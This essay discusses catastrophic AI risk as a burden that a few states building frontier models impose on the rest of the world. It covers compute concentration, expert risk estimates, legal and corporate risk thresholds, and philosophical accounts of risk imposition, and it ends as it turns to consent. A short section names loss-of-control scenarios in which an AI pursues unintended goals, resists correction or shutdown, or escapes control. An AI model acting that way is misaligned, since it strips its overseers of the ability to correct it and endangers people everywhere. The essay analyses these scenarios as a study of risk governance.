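# Catastrophic AI risk as a burden imposed on the whole world by a few states

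## Who builds the most powerful AI, who lives with the risk, and where limits on it are written

Frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, comes almost entirely from companies in the United States and China. Many people who study these models think there is some chance that one of them, or a successor, will play a part in killing or ruining people on a worldwide scale. This is a global catastrophic risk, and its extreme case is human extinction. A company that builds such a system exposes other people to a chance of harm, which philosophers call risk imposition, whether or not the harm ever happens. Similarly, a driver who speeds past a school imposes a risk even if they hit nobody.

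About four in five people live in neither country. These exposed populations bear the risk but have no vote in the building states, the states where companies develop frontier AI. Do they have a special claim on the limits written for this risk, and would that claim get them a veto, a hearing, compensation or a stricter limit? These are questions of ethics and law, and older disputes over nuclear fallout and greenhouse gases are relevant to them. So is the current situation, which is easier to establish.

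### Where companies build frontier AI

Training a frontier model takes a very large number of specialised chips, so the location of the chips is a fair guide to who can train one. *Geopolitics of AI*, a page where the research group Epoch AI tracks chips through customs records, puts 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made in China. The remaining 18% is spread among all other countries, which have some six and a half billion people. China's share is less certain because smugglers also bring in chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that they had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025, which would be roughly a third of China's total. The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

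The gap is wider among the largest data centres. China had three of the top sixty in July 2026, according to Epoch AI data reported in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026). One of China's largest, Huawei's centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Ownership is even more concentrated than location. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

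Finished models are concentrated in the same places as the chips. Dror Poleg, a writer who charts Epoch AI's database of notable models, finds that the United States and China now account for nearly all the estimated computing power used to train the frontier models in it. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart reported in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that the two highest scores on Epoch AI's index of general capability belonged to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Both companies have their headquarters in San Francisco.

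Most countries have little or none of the hardware. For *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025) surveyed the data centres of nine large cloud providers that together hold about 70% of the market. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, they found AI chips in 33 countries, but only 24 of those had chips suited to training models as well as running them. Brazil was the only South American country on the list, and South Africa the only African one. The survey misses small local providers, so the true count is probably a bit higher.

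In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 775 data centres outside the United States and concluded that building one at home does not guarantee sovereignty if a foreign company runs it. If sovereignty requires both a domestic location and a domestic owner, Hawkins and colleagues find that only the United States, China and a handful of European countries have it.

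The group of states building the most powerful AI is small however one defines it, but its exact membership is debatable. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so Britain arguably belongs. Taiwan's place is less clear because it does little AI development itself but could hold up a great deal of it elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip.

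Vashistha (2026), in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, concludes that the world outside America and China has little say in how companies build and test AI and how governments govern it. The essay's evidence covers researchers as well as machines. Newsroom America's *TIME Essay Warns AI Race Leaves Most of the World Behind* (2026) repeats one of its figures, from a Carnegie Endowment study of over 10,000 people with papers at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, one of the field's main gatherings. Three in four of them worked for American or Chinese employers.

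Some developers, many of them Chinese, publish their models for anyone to download, and after that the danger can come from a user in any country. Exposed populations therefore have some reason to worry about each other. But someone in one of the few states that build these models still decided to train the model and release it, and people elsewhere had no part in that decision.

### How it could go wrong, and how likely experts think that is

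People who worry about worldwide harm from AI mostly have three routes in mind. In a loss of control, an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend and gains enough resources and strategic skill that nobody can correct it or shut it down. In an engineered pandemic, someone uses a model's help to make and release a pathogen worse than natural ones. In an attack on infrastructure, someone uses a model against the computers that run power, water, hospitals or payments, perhaps in many countries at once.

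The third route has the most concrete evidence. Bogaart and colleagues describe an experiment in which GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, worked backwards from published security fixes to attack versions of Firefox that had not yet received them. It broke into six versions without human help, for about $1,000 each. The researchers ran the experiment offline, and reading files from a laptop is far less serious than blacking out a continent. But the experiment shows that one ingredient of a larger attack, a working software exploit, has become cheap.

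The largest recent attempt to estimate the likelihood of AI catastrophe is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). It reports a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk. Assuming that companies and governments carry on as they are, the panel put the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 at 10% or more for 18 of the 24. It gave the highest figure, 21.5%, to AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as weapons design, deception, hacking and spreading copies of themselves, and gave 16.6% to competitive racing between developers. Even assuming that people take practical precautions, five risks stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%.

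There are good reasons not to take these startling numbers at face value. In the study, a "catastrophic" outcome meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Those can be very different events. Hurricane Katrina did over $100 billion of damage and killed fewer than 2,000 people. An expert who gave 20% might have had a disaster like Katrina in mind, or a costly week-long failure of payment systems, and we can't tell which from the published average.

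Simple arithmetic shows the same problem. If the 24 risks were independent, with 18 at 10% and six at 5%, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe until 2030 would be 0.9¹⁸ × 0.95⁶, or about 11%. Probably few of the panel think catastrophe by 2030 is 89% likely. So the risks must overlap heavily, or the panel had a low bar for catastrophe in mind, or the numbers are too high. The risks do overlap heavily, since a model that helps someone make a bioweapon, for example, fits at least two categories. Saeri and colleagues warn that the figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies.

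Estimates for extinction alone are lower, and forecasters disagree about them more. Saeri and colleagues cite a roughly 3% chance of human extinction from AI this century. This was the median estimate among specialists in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting tournament held in 2022, before ChatGPT existed. The tournament's superforecasters, generalists with strong records on shorter-range questions, put the chance at 0.38%, and months of argument between the two groups did little to close the gap. Nobody has a track record of predicting extinction, so there is no way to check which group deserves more trust.

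The question about exposed populations still matters if the chance of extinction is well below either figure. With a little over eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-thousand chance means an expected eight million deaths, more than six million of them outside the United States and China. Anyone who dismisses the question because extinction is unlikely needs to be confident that the chance is far lower than one in a thousand.

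### Extinction and lesser catastrophes

Someone in Lagos and someone in San Francisco would lose the same thing in an extinction. If the person in Lagos has a stronger claim, it must rest on something other than the size of the harm, perhaps the lack of a vote or of a share in the profits.

A catastrophe that kills one person in a hundred will not kill evenly. Covid-19 is the obvious precedent. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a first dose of vaccine, while most people in rich countries had. The World Health Organization estimated 14.9 million excess deaths over 2020 and 2021, 53% of them in lower-middle-income countries, which hold a little over two-fifths of the world's people. Low-income countries had only 4% of the deaths, less than their share of the population, partly because Covid mostly killed old people and those countries have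 young populations. Poor record-keeping may explain some of the rest of the gap. A designed pathogen that killed people of every age would remove the protection of a young population, and these countries would still have weak hospitals.

It is harder to predict whether attacks on infrastructure would hurt rich or poor countries more. Rich countries depend more on the grid, but they also have repair crews, spare equipment and the money to buy food abroad when supply chains fail. A village that never had mains electricity loses nothing directly when power stations stop, but its people may still go hungry if ports, fuel depots and banks stop too.

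Saeri and colleagues found a related mismatch. Their panel judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable to AI risks, and gave developers, governments and standards bodies the most responsibility for dealing with them. They call this a form of moral hazard, because those best placed to prevent the harm are not the ones it would hit hardest. The ratings compare types of actor and sectors of the economy rather than countries, so evidence that people in Bangladesh are in more danger than people in Belgium has to come from what we know about hospitals and power grids.

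A limit that guards only against extinction does not cover the outcomes in which exposed populations would do worst.

### What a limit on catastrophic risk would look like

A catastrophic-risk specification is a written statement of the outcomes an AI system must not cause and the maximum probability allowed for them, called the risk limit. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, gives the most developed account of how to put such a specification into practice. Ordinary safety testing looks for failures across many cases but doesn't establish what a system will do in untested ones. The paper proposes something closer to what engineers provide for a bridge, a calculation showing that the chance of failure stays below a stated figure.

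It has three parts. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect the world, including what its authors don't know. The *safety specification* says, in terms of that model, which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification. Since nobody knows exactly how the world works, the world model can be a whole set *W* of candidate descriptions, and the guarantee then takes roughly this form:

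P_w(the system violates the specification) ≤ ε, for every w in W

Here P_w is the probability according to description w, and ε (epsilon) is the risk limit.

Suppose an AI system balances supply and demand on a national power grid. The world model would contain the physics of the network and a range of assumptions about weather and demand. The specification might forbid any blackout that cuts off more than 100,000 homes for over an hour. The verifier would have to prove that, under every assumption in the range, the chance of such a blackout stays below, say, one in a million per year.

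Such a proof is believable for a power grid, but much less so for a general-purpose model that talks to hundreds of millions of people. The world model would then have to cover what people do with the answers, and no one can write the equations for that. The proof is also only as good as the world model it relies on. If the set *W* leaves out the ways things really go wrong, people can die even though the theorem is true. This is a particular worry for exposed populations, because modellers who use hospitals and death records from rich countries will tend to get a pandemic's death toll wrong everywhere else.

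Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed £59 million to the idea through a programme called Safeguarded AI, with Dalrymple as its director. In 2025 the agency dropped its plan to fund a new organisation to build the machine-learning part, because general-purpose models were improving so fast that a special-purpose system looked like a poor use of the money. The programme turned instead to the mathematical tools people need to write specifications and check proofs against them. No developer has published a guarantee of this kind for a frontier model in general use.

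The proposal does make clear right away which choices people have to make. A proof can show that a system stays under ε, but someone has to decide what ε should be and whose deaths the specification should count.

### Whose deaths count in the limits already written

Legislators and companies have already written down what they mean by a catastrophe, and they don't agree.

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on the developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Article 3 defines that as a risk specific to the most capable models that has a significant impact on the Union market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Harm to health or safety therefore enters the definition as a cause of the impact on the Union market, and Article 55 requires developers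 to assess and mitigate systemic risks "at Union level". The definition would cover a pandemic that reached every continent, because it would kill Europeans, but on the most natural reading it would cover a pandemic confined to South Asia only through its effects on Europe.

The EU reasonably legislates for itself, but its AI Act also binds American and Chinese companies that sell there. People elsewhere may therefore get some protection as a by-product, though European legislators can weaken it without consulting them.

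California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape from its developer's or user's control. The definition does not limit the victims' nationality or location, so deaths outside the United States count too.

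California's law is more inclusive than the EU's about whose deaths count, but its enforcement is still local. Developers report serious safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, and only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalties, so a family in Dhaka is covered by the definition but has no way to invoke it.

The companies' own documents set higher thresholds. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* addresses "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets a threshold for models that would help people with modest resources cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but does not specify a number of deaths.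 Neither document excludes people abroad. The threshold for the same or nearly the same term is therefore 50 casualties in California, thousands for OpenAI and a million deaths in the study by Saeri and colleagues.

Death thresholds count every life equally, but financial thresholds value property and lost output at market prices, which are low where people are poor. Kenya's entire economy produces something over $100 billion a year, so an attack that wiped out a full year of its output would fall short of "hundreds of billions", while losses in a bad month on Wall Street could easily exceed that. A disaster that size would usually kill enough people to meet the death threshold anyway. But for slower harms, where people lose their livelihoods and investigators can trace few deaths, the financial test may be the only one that applies, and it puts the poorest people at a disadvantage.

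All four texts also lack a risk limit. California's law refers to a "material" risk and leaves large developers to write and publish their own thresholds. The EU Act's code of practice also has developers set their own criteria for acceptable systemic risk. OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm but doesn't quantify "sufficiently", and it allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. These documents describe the outcome to avoid but give no value for ε in the inequality above. In practice, a few companies in the building states choose that value and don't have to publish it.

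## When exposing someone to a risk wrongs them

A company that sets its own risk limit and stays under it may still wrong the people it exposes to that risk, even if it never hurts anyone. Whether it does depends on what makes imposing a risk wrong, which philosophers have found hard to explain.

Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, tests the view that we wrong people only when we harm them. In the example, a man puts one bullet in a revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at a sleeping neighbour's head and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty and the neighbour never finds out. The philosopher Judith Thomson called this a "pure" risk, because no harm comes of it. Almost everyone thinks the man has wronged his neighbour anyway. Smith points out that no amount of fun could justify the act, that a bystander may use force to stop it, and that the state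 may punish it.

If everyone had a right not to be put at any risk by others, driving through a town would violate the rights of everyone who lives there. Making toast would violate the neighbors' rights, since toasters occasionally start fires that kill people next door. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis, because people could do very little without violating someone's rights.

If only risks above a certain probability violated a right, some cases of Russian roulette would not count as violations. Suppose the threshold is one in 500,000. Smith imagines a man playing Russian roulette on a sleeping person with a revolver picked at random from 100,000, only one of which holds a bullet. Each revolver has six chambers, so the sleeper's chance of dying is one in 600,000, which is below the threshold.

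Thresholds also give people a reason to spread a risk across more people. Smith borrows a case from the philosopher David McCarthy, in which a man wants to get rid of a toxic chemical. If he dumps it in a pond he shares with one neighbour, the neighbour has a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposure to a harmful amount. If he dumps it in a river, each of a million people downstream has a one-in-a-million chance. If the threshold lies between those two probabilities, using the pond violates the neighbour's right but using the river violates no one's, even though it has a 63% chance of harming someone.

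Robert Nozick raised this problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He also argued, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), that if stealing even a pin violates the owner's rights, it is hard to see why small probabilities of harm should be permissible when small harms are not.

We can test the more serious answers on one example. Suppose a country of 300 million people is considering a project that would certainly give each of its citizens one more year of healthy life. The project has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone on Earth, and no chance of causing any smaller accident. People abroad would get nothing from it. The world has eight billion people, who have an average of 40 years left to live.

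Real projects don't come with sure benefits or known probabilities, but the example is useful because philosophers who agree about the sleeper disagree about the project. The risk to any one person is also familiar in size, about equal to an American's chance of dying on the roads over eight or nine years.

### Rights and compensation

McCarthy accepts that imposing any risk, however small, infringes a right, but denies that this would forbid almost all action. Suppose someone who will die without a drug takes it from another person's stockpile because there is no time to ask. This infringes the owner's right, but the reasons for taking the drug are strong enough to make it permissible. Drivers likewise infringe pedestrians' rights by putting them at risk, but may drive if their reasons are good enough. Rights theorists often add that anyone who infringes a right must compensate the person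 who holds it.

This view gives the right answer in the river case, since dumping the chemical there infringes a million rights and using the pond infringes only one. It does less well with toast, because if wanting toast is enough to justify infringing the neighbours' rights, those rights must be weak. McCarthy also has to explain why making toast is permissible and what the man with 100,000 revolvers does is not, given that both infringe a right and impose a tiny risk. Following a suggestion of Thomson's, he answers that the gunman intends to impose the risk and the person making toast does not.

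Smith has a good reply to this. Suppose the man's toaster is broken, and a third party offers him a slice of toast if he plays the 100,000-revolver game on his neighbour. He only wants the toast, but he acts about as badly as someone who enjoys the danger. If Smith is right, it is also a weak excuse that the people running the project don't want to kill anyone.

Smith proposes that a risk can be high in a sense unrelated to probability. An outcome is normal if it would need no special explanation. The gun going off would need none, however many revolvers there were, but if making toast kills the neighbour, investigators will look for a cause such as faulty wiring or a gas leak. Smith suggests that we have a right against risks whose bad outcome would be fairly normal.

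Whether the project violates this right depends on why it might kill everyone. If a dozen independent safeguards would all have to fail, extinction would be a freak event. If the engineers can't say what would prevent extinction, and only estimate that it probably won't happen, the project looks more like the revolver. Two projects with the same 1 in 1,000 risk of extinction could therefore differ morally, which seems right.

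The rights approach runs into serious trouble when the debt to victims cannot be paid. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) quotes Nozick's standard for full compensation, which is that the victim ends up no worse off than if the act had never happened. Money rarely achieves this for a death, but it can go to the dead person's children. Extinction would leave no court to order payment and nobody to make or receive it. So if a country may run the project only on condition that it fully compensates the people it kills, it may not run the project.

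The country could try paying everyone abroad in advance. If we price a death at $1 million, a 1 in 1,000 chance of death is priced at $1,000, and the payments would total $7.7 trillion. A rich country might consider that cheap, since it is about $26,000 for each citizen who gains a year of life.

A smaller case from Endörfer shows what is wrong with this. Jeb is an Amish farmer who lives under a flight path and never flies. Ten million people are in his position, and each has a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of being seriously injured by a part falling off an aeroplane. Jeb is unlucky and loses an arm. Suppose $500,000 would compensate him for the injury. An airline could promise to pay that sum to anyone it injures, or it could pay all ten million people 50 cents each beforehand and owe Jeb nothing more. The two schemes have the same expected value for each person, but it would be callous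 to tell Jeb after the accident that the 50 cents was his compensation.

For extinction, the 50-cent scheme is the only one available. The payment might still be worth having, since a thousand dollars is a lot of money in much of the world and most recipients would live to spend it. But it would compensate them only for being exposed to the risk, not for the loss if extinction occurred. The scheme also assumes that the country may set the price alone and that people abroad must accept it, which raises a question about consent.

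Some philosophers have concluded that risks of this kind need a different rule. In *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint*, Hayenhjelm proposes that it is wrong to risk a harm greater than anyone could realistically repair. This rule would also forbid risking some catastrophes short of extinction. If one person in a hundred died, nearly eight billion survivors would have claims, but compensation at $1 million a death would total $80 trillion, more than twice the yearly output of the United States.

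In *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016), Holm argues that neither thresholds nor duties of compensation have so far succeeded in defending a right against risk. That may be too strong for everyday risks, where insurance works tolerably well, but he seems correct about compensation in the case of catastrophic AI risk.

### Expected value

A utilitarian can avoid the puzzle about rights by holding that the right act is the one with the highest expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value times its probability. Driving passes this test easily because it brings large benefits at a small risk. Playing Russian roulette on a sleeping person fails because the sleeper's expected loss is much bigger than the player's fun.

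The project's expected loss is 8 billion × 40 × 1/1,000, or 320 million years of life, and its gain is 300 million, so by this test the country should not go ahead. But if the country had 330 million citizens instead of 300 million, the project would pass. Someone in Peru might reasonably ask why the size of that country's population should determine whether it may endanger her.

A utilitarian calculation of expected value does not account for one group getting the benefit while another carries most of the risk. As the encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* points out, utilitarian theory makes no moral distinction between endangering yourself for some gain and endangering someone else for the same gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with a choice between exposing one person to a 90% chance of death and exposing a hundred people to a 1% chance each. A utilitarian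 who maximises expected value must expose the one person, since 0.9 expected deaths is fewer than one, but many people would rather spread the danger.

Utilitarians can reply that their method is at least impartial, because it gives a death in Peru the same weight as a death in the country that runs the project. The EU's AI Act doesn't give people outside Europe equal weight, and a government that counted foreign lives at full value would have to abandon many projects. Utilitarians can also point out, as the Stanford Encyclopedia does, that utilitarianism doesn't require maximising expected value. A more cautious utilitarian could judge each option by its worst possible outcome. But taken literally, that rule would forbid anything with even a one-in-a-trillion chance of ending the world.

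The expected loss is far larger if it includes people who have not been born. *Longtermism and aggregation* (Curran 2025) cites an estimate by Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill that the expected number of future people is at least 100 trillion. A 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing all of those lives is an expected loss of 100 billion lives, which is far greater than any benefit to a single country.

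This gives exposed populations only fragile protection. Suppose the project would also cut the chance of extinction from other causes by 2 in 1,000. It would then save far more future lives than it risks, and the same arithmetic would require the country to go ahead whatever people abroad think. Their deaths barely affect the total, so they are safe only as long as their interests happen to coincide with those of future people.

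### What each person could reasonably reject

Contractualists don't add up benefits and burdens across people. In T. M. Scanlon's version, set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), an act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. People may object to a principle only on their own behalf, so they can't combine their complaints. A person can't reasonably reject a principle if every alternative would burden somebody else much more.

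Endörfer gives the example of Bob, whose death would spare ten million people slight discomfort. Bob has a very strong objection to a rule that lets us kill him. None of the ten million has more than a slight objection to a rule that protects Bob, so killing him is wrong.

This works well when we know who will suffer, as in Bob's case. But before the accident, Jeb is just one of ten million people who each have a tiny chance of losing an arm. Scanlon, James Lenman, Rahul Kumar and other contractualists have therefore had to ask whether to measure his complaint before or after the accident.

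*Ex ante* contractualists measure a person's complaint against a rule by how the rule affects that person's prospects. Jeb's complaint is an injury discounted to a millionth of its weight, and banning air travel would burden each passenger more than that, so people may fly. *Ex post* contractualists measure complaints by how people can be expected to end up. With ten million people under the flight paths, somebody will almost certainly lose an arm or worse, and that person's complaint, at full weight, is greater than any passenger's interest in flying.

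Endörfer notes that the *ex post* view would seem to ban air travel and many other ordinary activities. Critics have treated this as the view's main fault, but he argues that compensation removes much of the problem. If Jeb gets his $500,000, his remaining burden may be small enough for air travel to be acceptable.

Surprisingly, the *ex ante* view favors permitting the project. A 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 40 years is an expected loss of about 15 days. Each citizen of the country bears that loss too, but also gains a year. Each citizen would therefore lose about 24 times as much from a ban as each person abroad would lose from permission. The view doesn't let people pool their complaints, so it doesn't matter that the people abroad outnumber the citizens by more than 25 to one.

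An *ex ante* contractualist who looks only at these prospects must allow the project, and would have to even if the benefit were only five weeks of life per citizen. The world would then lose about eleven times as many expected years of life as it gained, so a theory designed to protect individuals from being outweighed by large numbers of other people would be more permissive here than utilitarianism.

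*Contractualism and social risk* (Frick 2015) is the best-known defence of the *ex ante* view. Some of its central cases concern mass vaccination, where every child faces the same gamble, so it is natural to ask whether the gamble is a good one for each of them. The project differs because one group takes the benefit and the other only loses. Endörfer, borrowing a term from Frick, calls such cases competitive at the *ex ante* stage, and thinks the need to justify a risk to the people who bear it is plainest in them.

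*Ex ante* contractualists can give people abroad some grounds to object. Endörfer cites Yunmeng Cai's principle that people can reject a risk if a lower one would bring a similar benefit. So if another six months of testing would halve the chance of extinction, people abroad could reject going ahead without it. But once no precaution can lower the risk further without giving up much of the benefit, they have no further complaint on this view.

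The *ex post* view is much stricter in one version of the example, where the 1 in 1,000 risks are independent, as if each person on Earth drew a separate lottery ticket. About eight million people would die, give or take a few thousand. On this view, each of them would have a complaint at full weight, and the project would be plainly wrong.

In the actual example the tickets are linked, so that either everyone dies or nobody does. Curran argues that the *ex post* view then loses most of its force. In her case, a philanthropist called Arthur can pay either for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients, or for AI safety research that will halve a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophe killing 100 million people. The research saves 50 lives in expectation, but there is no possible outcome in which 50 people die. The research will almost certainly save nobody, so each of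 the 100 million complaints must be discounted enormously, and Arthur should treat the patients.

Endörfer's definition of a foreseeable harm leads to the same conclusion. He counts a harm as foreseeable when the chance that at least one person suffers it is close to one, and allows that *ex post* contractualists might discount less likely harms. The chance that the project kills anybody is 1 in 1,000, so discounting shrinks the *ex post* complaint to about the same size as the *ex ante* one. This is strange, because the same number of expected deaths becomes easier to justify if the deaths would all come together and end humanity.

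There are at least three ways to resist it. First, Curran is writing about whom to help, and most people think it's worse to endanger someone than to fail to rescue them. Second, Arthur's alternative was to save ten people from near-certain death, while the project offers a year of extra life, which counts for less against a risk of dying. Third, Curran describes a test for when a small complaint is too trivial to count against a large one. Harry sees a child choking on the other side of a fairly dangerous road, and he must cross because his tiny risk of death is no excuse. But it's doubtful that Harry would have to accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of death to give a healthy stranger one more year. If he may refuse, then complaints about the project are serious enough to count. Some contractualists allow complaints that pass such a test to be added up, and adding them up restores the narrow verdict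 against the project.

Another reply is that contractualists judge general principles, and a principle that allows one such project allows others. After a thousand projects, the chance of extinction would be 63%, and at some point it becomes hard to claim that nobody could foresee any deaths. The country could propose a principle that allows only one project ever, but every other country would want to know why that project should be the one allowed.

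The deepest reply, which Endörfer attributes to Kumar, is that people can also object to what it means to permit a certain kind of conduct, apart from its consequences. Someone in Peru could object to a rule that lets strangers risk her life for a benefit she won't share, even if her expected loss is only 15 days. This seems closer to what bothers people about the example. But it needs an account of why the conduct is objectionable, and calculating the size of people's complaints doesn't provide one.

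Contractualists also disagree about whether extinction is worse than the deaths it involves. Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, argues that on a contractualist view extinction can be wrong only because of the pain and death of existing people and the psychological trauma. On this view, the people who would never be born and the loss of civilisation as such don't count. Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, dispute this conclusion, which Frick shares in part, and question how it treats merely possible people. If Finneron-Burns is right, the wrong the project does is done to people now living, so exposed populations have a complaint of their own that doesn't depend on whether their safety is good for the next 100 trillion people.

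### A fair exchange of risks

Sven Ove Hansson argues in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003; summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia) that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others, but that an exchange of risks and benefits can override it. I may expose you to the risk of my driving if you may do the same to me. More generally, I may expose you to a risk if doing so is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to your advantage. Even if you don't drive, you may benefit from ambulances and deliveries, or from being allowed to run a chemical plant that puts me at risk.

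This explains, without appealing to probability, why the sleeper is wronged, since a system of midnight Russian roulette benefits no one. It also implies that the country may not impose the project's risk on people abroad, because they get nothing in return.

The country's natural response is to offer the rest of the world something in return. An extra month of healthy life for everyone on Earth would more than make up for the fifteen days they stand to lose. A month for foreigners and a year for citizens is hardly fair, but it leaves everyone with better prospects than no project would.

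The country can less easily offer reciprocity, which would mean letting every other country impose the same risk. Letting everyone drive makes the roads more dangerous, but tolerably so. If all 193 members of the United Nations ran a project like this one, the chance of extinction would be about 18%. Permission therefore can't extend to every country, and those that go first use up tolerable risk that others then can't impose.

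Hansson's account is less clear about where the system begins and ends. The country might argue that people abroad already benefit from its vaccines, aircraft and seed varieties, and that the project is part of a package that has been very good for them. By that reasoning, almost any single outrage would be acceptable if the rest of the package was good enough. Hansson can answer that the system must be equitable as well as advantageous, and it's hard to call a system equitable if it would serve people abroad just as well without the project. That seems to me the right reply, though it depends heavily on the word "equitable".

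The account also leaves out whether people have a say in the risks they bear. A benevolent empire could distribute risks and benefits so fairly that everyone came out ahead, but some people would still feel wronged if it never asked anyone's opinion.

### Lost options and domination

John Oberdiek argues that imposing a risk on someone wrongs her by narrowing her choices. He compares it to laying death traps in her way. Even if she never steps on one, she has fewer safe paths to choose from, and so less control over her own life. The sleeper loses safe options without knowing it. The project leaves no safe path for anyone, because its risk reaches everywhere on Earth.

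Rowe argues in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm* that risks as Oberdiek understands them do no harm in themselves. Oberdiek defines a risk by the evidence a reasonable person would use to estimate it, but evidence that there is a trap on a path doesn't put one there. Likewise, if an AI project was never going to kill anyone, people's options were safe all along. Oberdiek could still appeal to another part of his view, that people who impose risks claim an authority over other people's lives that isn't theirs, and this complaint applies even if those people's options were safe.

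Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022), in *Dominating Risk Impositions*, base their account on this idea of authority. They begin with Chandler, Arizona, where residents slashed the tyres of self-driving cars that a company was testing on their streets. One resident, whose son was nearly hit by one of the cars, complained that nobody had asked the family whether they wanted to take part in a beta test. Companies had moved their tests to Arizona from states with stricter rules, and no law required them to consult residents.

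Maheshwari and Nyholm draw on the republican tradition in political philosophy, in which freedom means that nobody has unchecked power over you. A slave whose master never interferes is still unfree, because the master could interfere. On their account, a risk is dominating when it leaves people's safety at the mercy of someone who can act at will and with impunity.

The project fits this description unusually well. People abroad can't escape the risk and have no control over the decision. The country would have almost complete impunity, since nobody would be left to punish it if the project went wrong, and nobody would have an injury to complain of otherwise. Paying everyone $1,000 would not change any of this, and Maheshwari and Nyholm doubt that money alone can remedy domination. They suggest giving exposed people a part in the decision, along with ways to contest it and hold those who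 impose the risk to account.

An obvious worry is that throwing a frisbee in a park also puts strangers at the thrower's mercy. Maheshwari and Nyholm accept that there may be a trace of domination in this, but think the benefits of letting people play outweigh it. That is sensible, but it means the account can't stand alone, because the domination has to be weighed against the benefits, and the weighing must consider the size of the risk. A fair procedure doesn't make a risk small, either. If a world assembly approved a project with a one-in-three chance of extinction, the size of the risk would still make the project objectionable.

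The account also does little to explain how risks wrong people who can't exercise republican freedom. About two billion of the people exposed to the project are children under 15, and it seems odd to describe the wrong done to a baby in terms of its political status. Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that imposing a risk can be wrong for more than one reason, and that a failure of care may explain the wrong done to the baby.

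### Sharing the benefit and the decision

Two changes to the example show further differences between the accounts. In the first, everyone on Earth gains a year of healthy life, instead of only the citizens of one country. In the second, everyone gains the year and people abroad also have an effective say in whether the project goes ahead. The risk stays at 1 in 1,000 in both cases.

| Account | Only one country gains | Everyone gains | Everyone gains and has a say |
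|---|---|---|---|
| Rights with compensation | Wrong | Acceptable only if a benefit in advance counts as compensation | The same, unless people waive their rights |
| Expected value, living people only | Wrong, narrowly | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Expected value, with 100 trillion future people | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| *Ex ante* contractualism, on prospects alone | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |
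| *Ex post* contractualism | Depends on the discount for linked deaths | Depends on the discount | Depends on the discount |
| Fair exchange | Wrong | Acceptable if the wider system is equitable | Acceptable if the wider system is equitable |
| Domination | Wrong | Still dominating | No longer dominating, though perhaps wrong for other reasons |

The result in the *ex ante* row is the hardest to believe, because it compares one citizen with one person abroad and ignores everybody else, when the whole danger is that the same thing happens to everybody. Most of the other accounts count against the original project, but their reasons would lead to different remedies. Sharing the benefit largely meets Hansson's objection, but it does nothing for people not yet born, who can only be helped by a lower risk.

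Only under the domination account is having no say a wrong in itself, so a country that shared every benefit of the project would still have to give up some control over it. The people exposed to the risk would need a way to stop the project or change its terms, and it is far from obvious how eight billion people could use one.

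## What consent could mean when eight billion people are exposed

Medicine has the most developed rules about asking people before endangering them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, these rules replaced an older practice during the twentieth century, in which patients trusted the doctor to know best. The Nuremberg Code, which came out of the 1947 trial of Nazi doctors, calls a research subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential". Some people have since proposed using informed consent to justify the risks of new technology, and Asveld (2006), in *Informed consent in the fields of medical and technological practice*, asks how comparable medicine and technology are.

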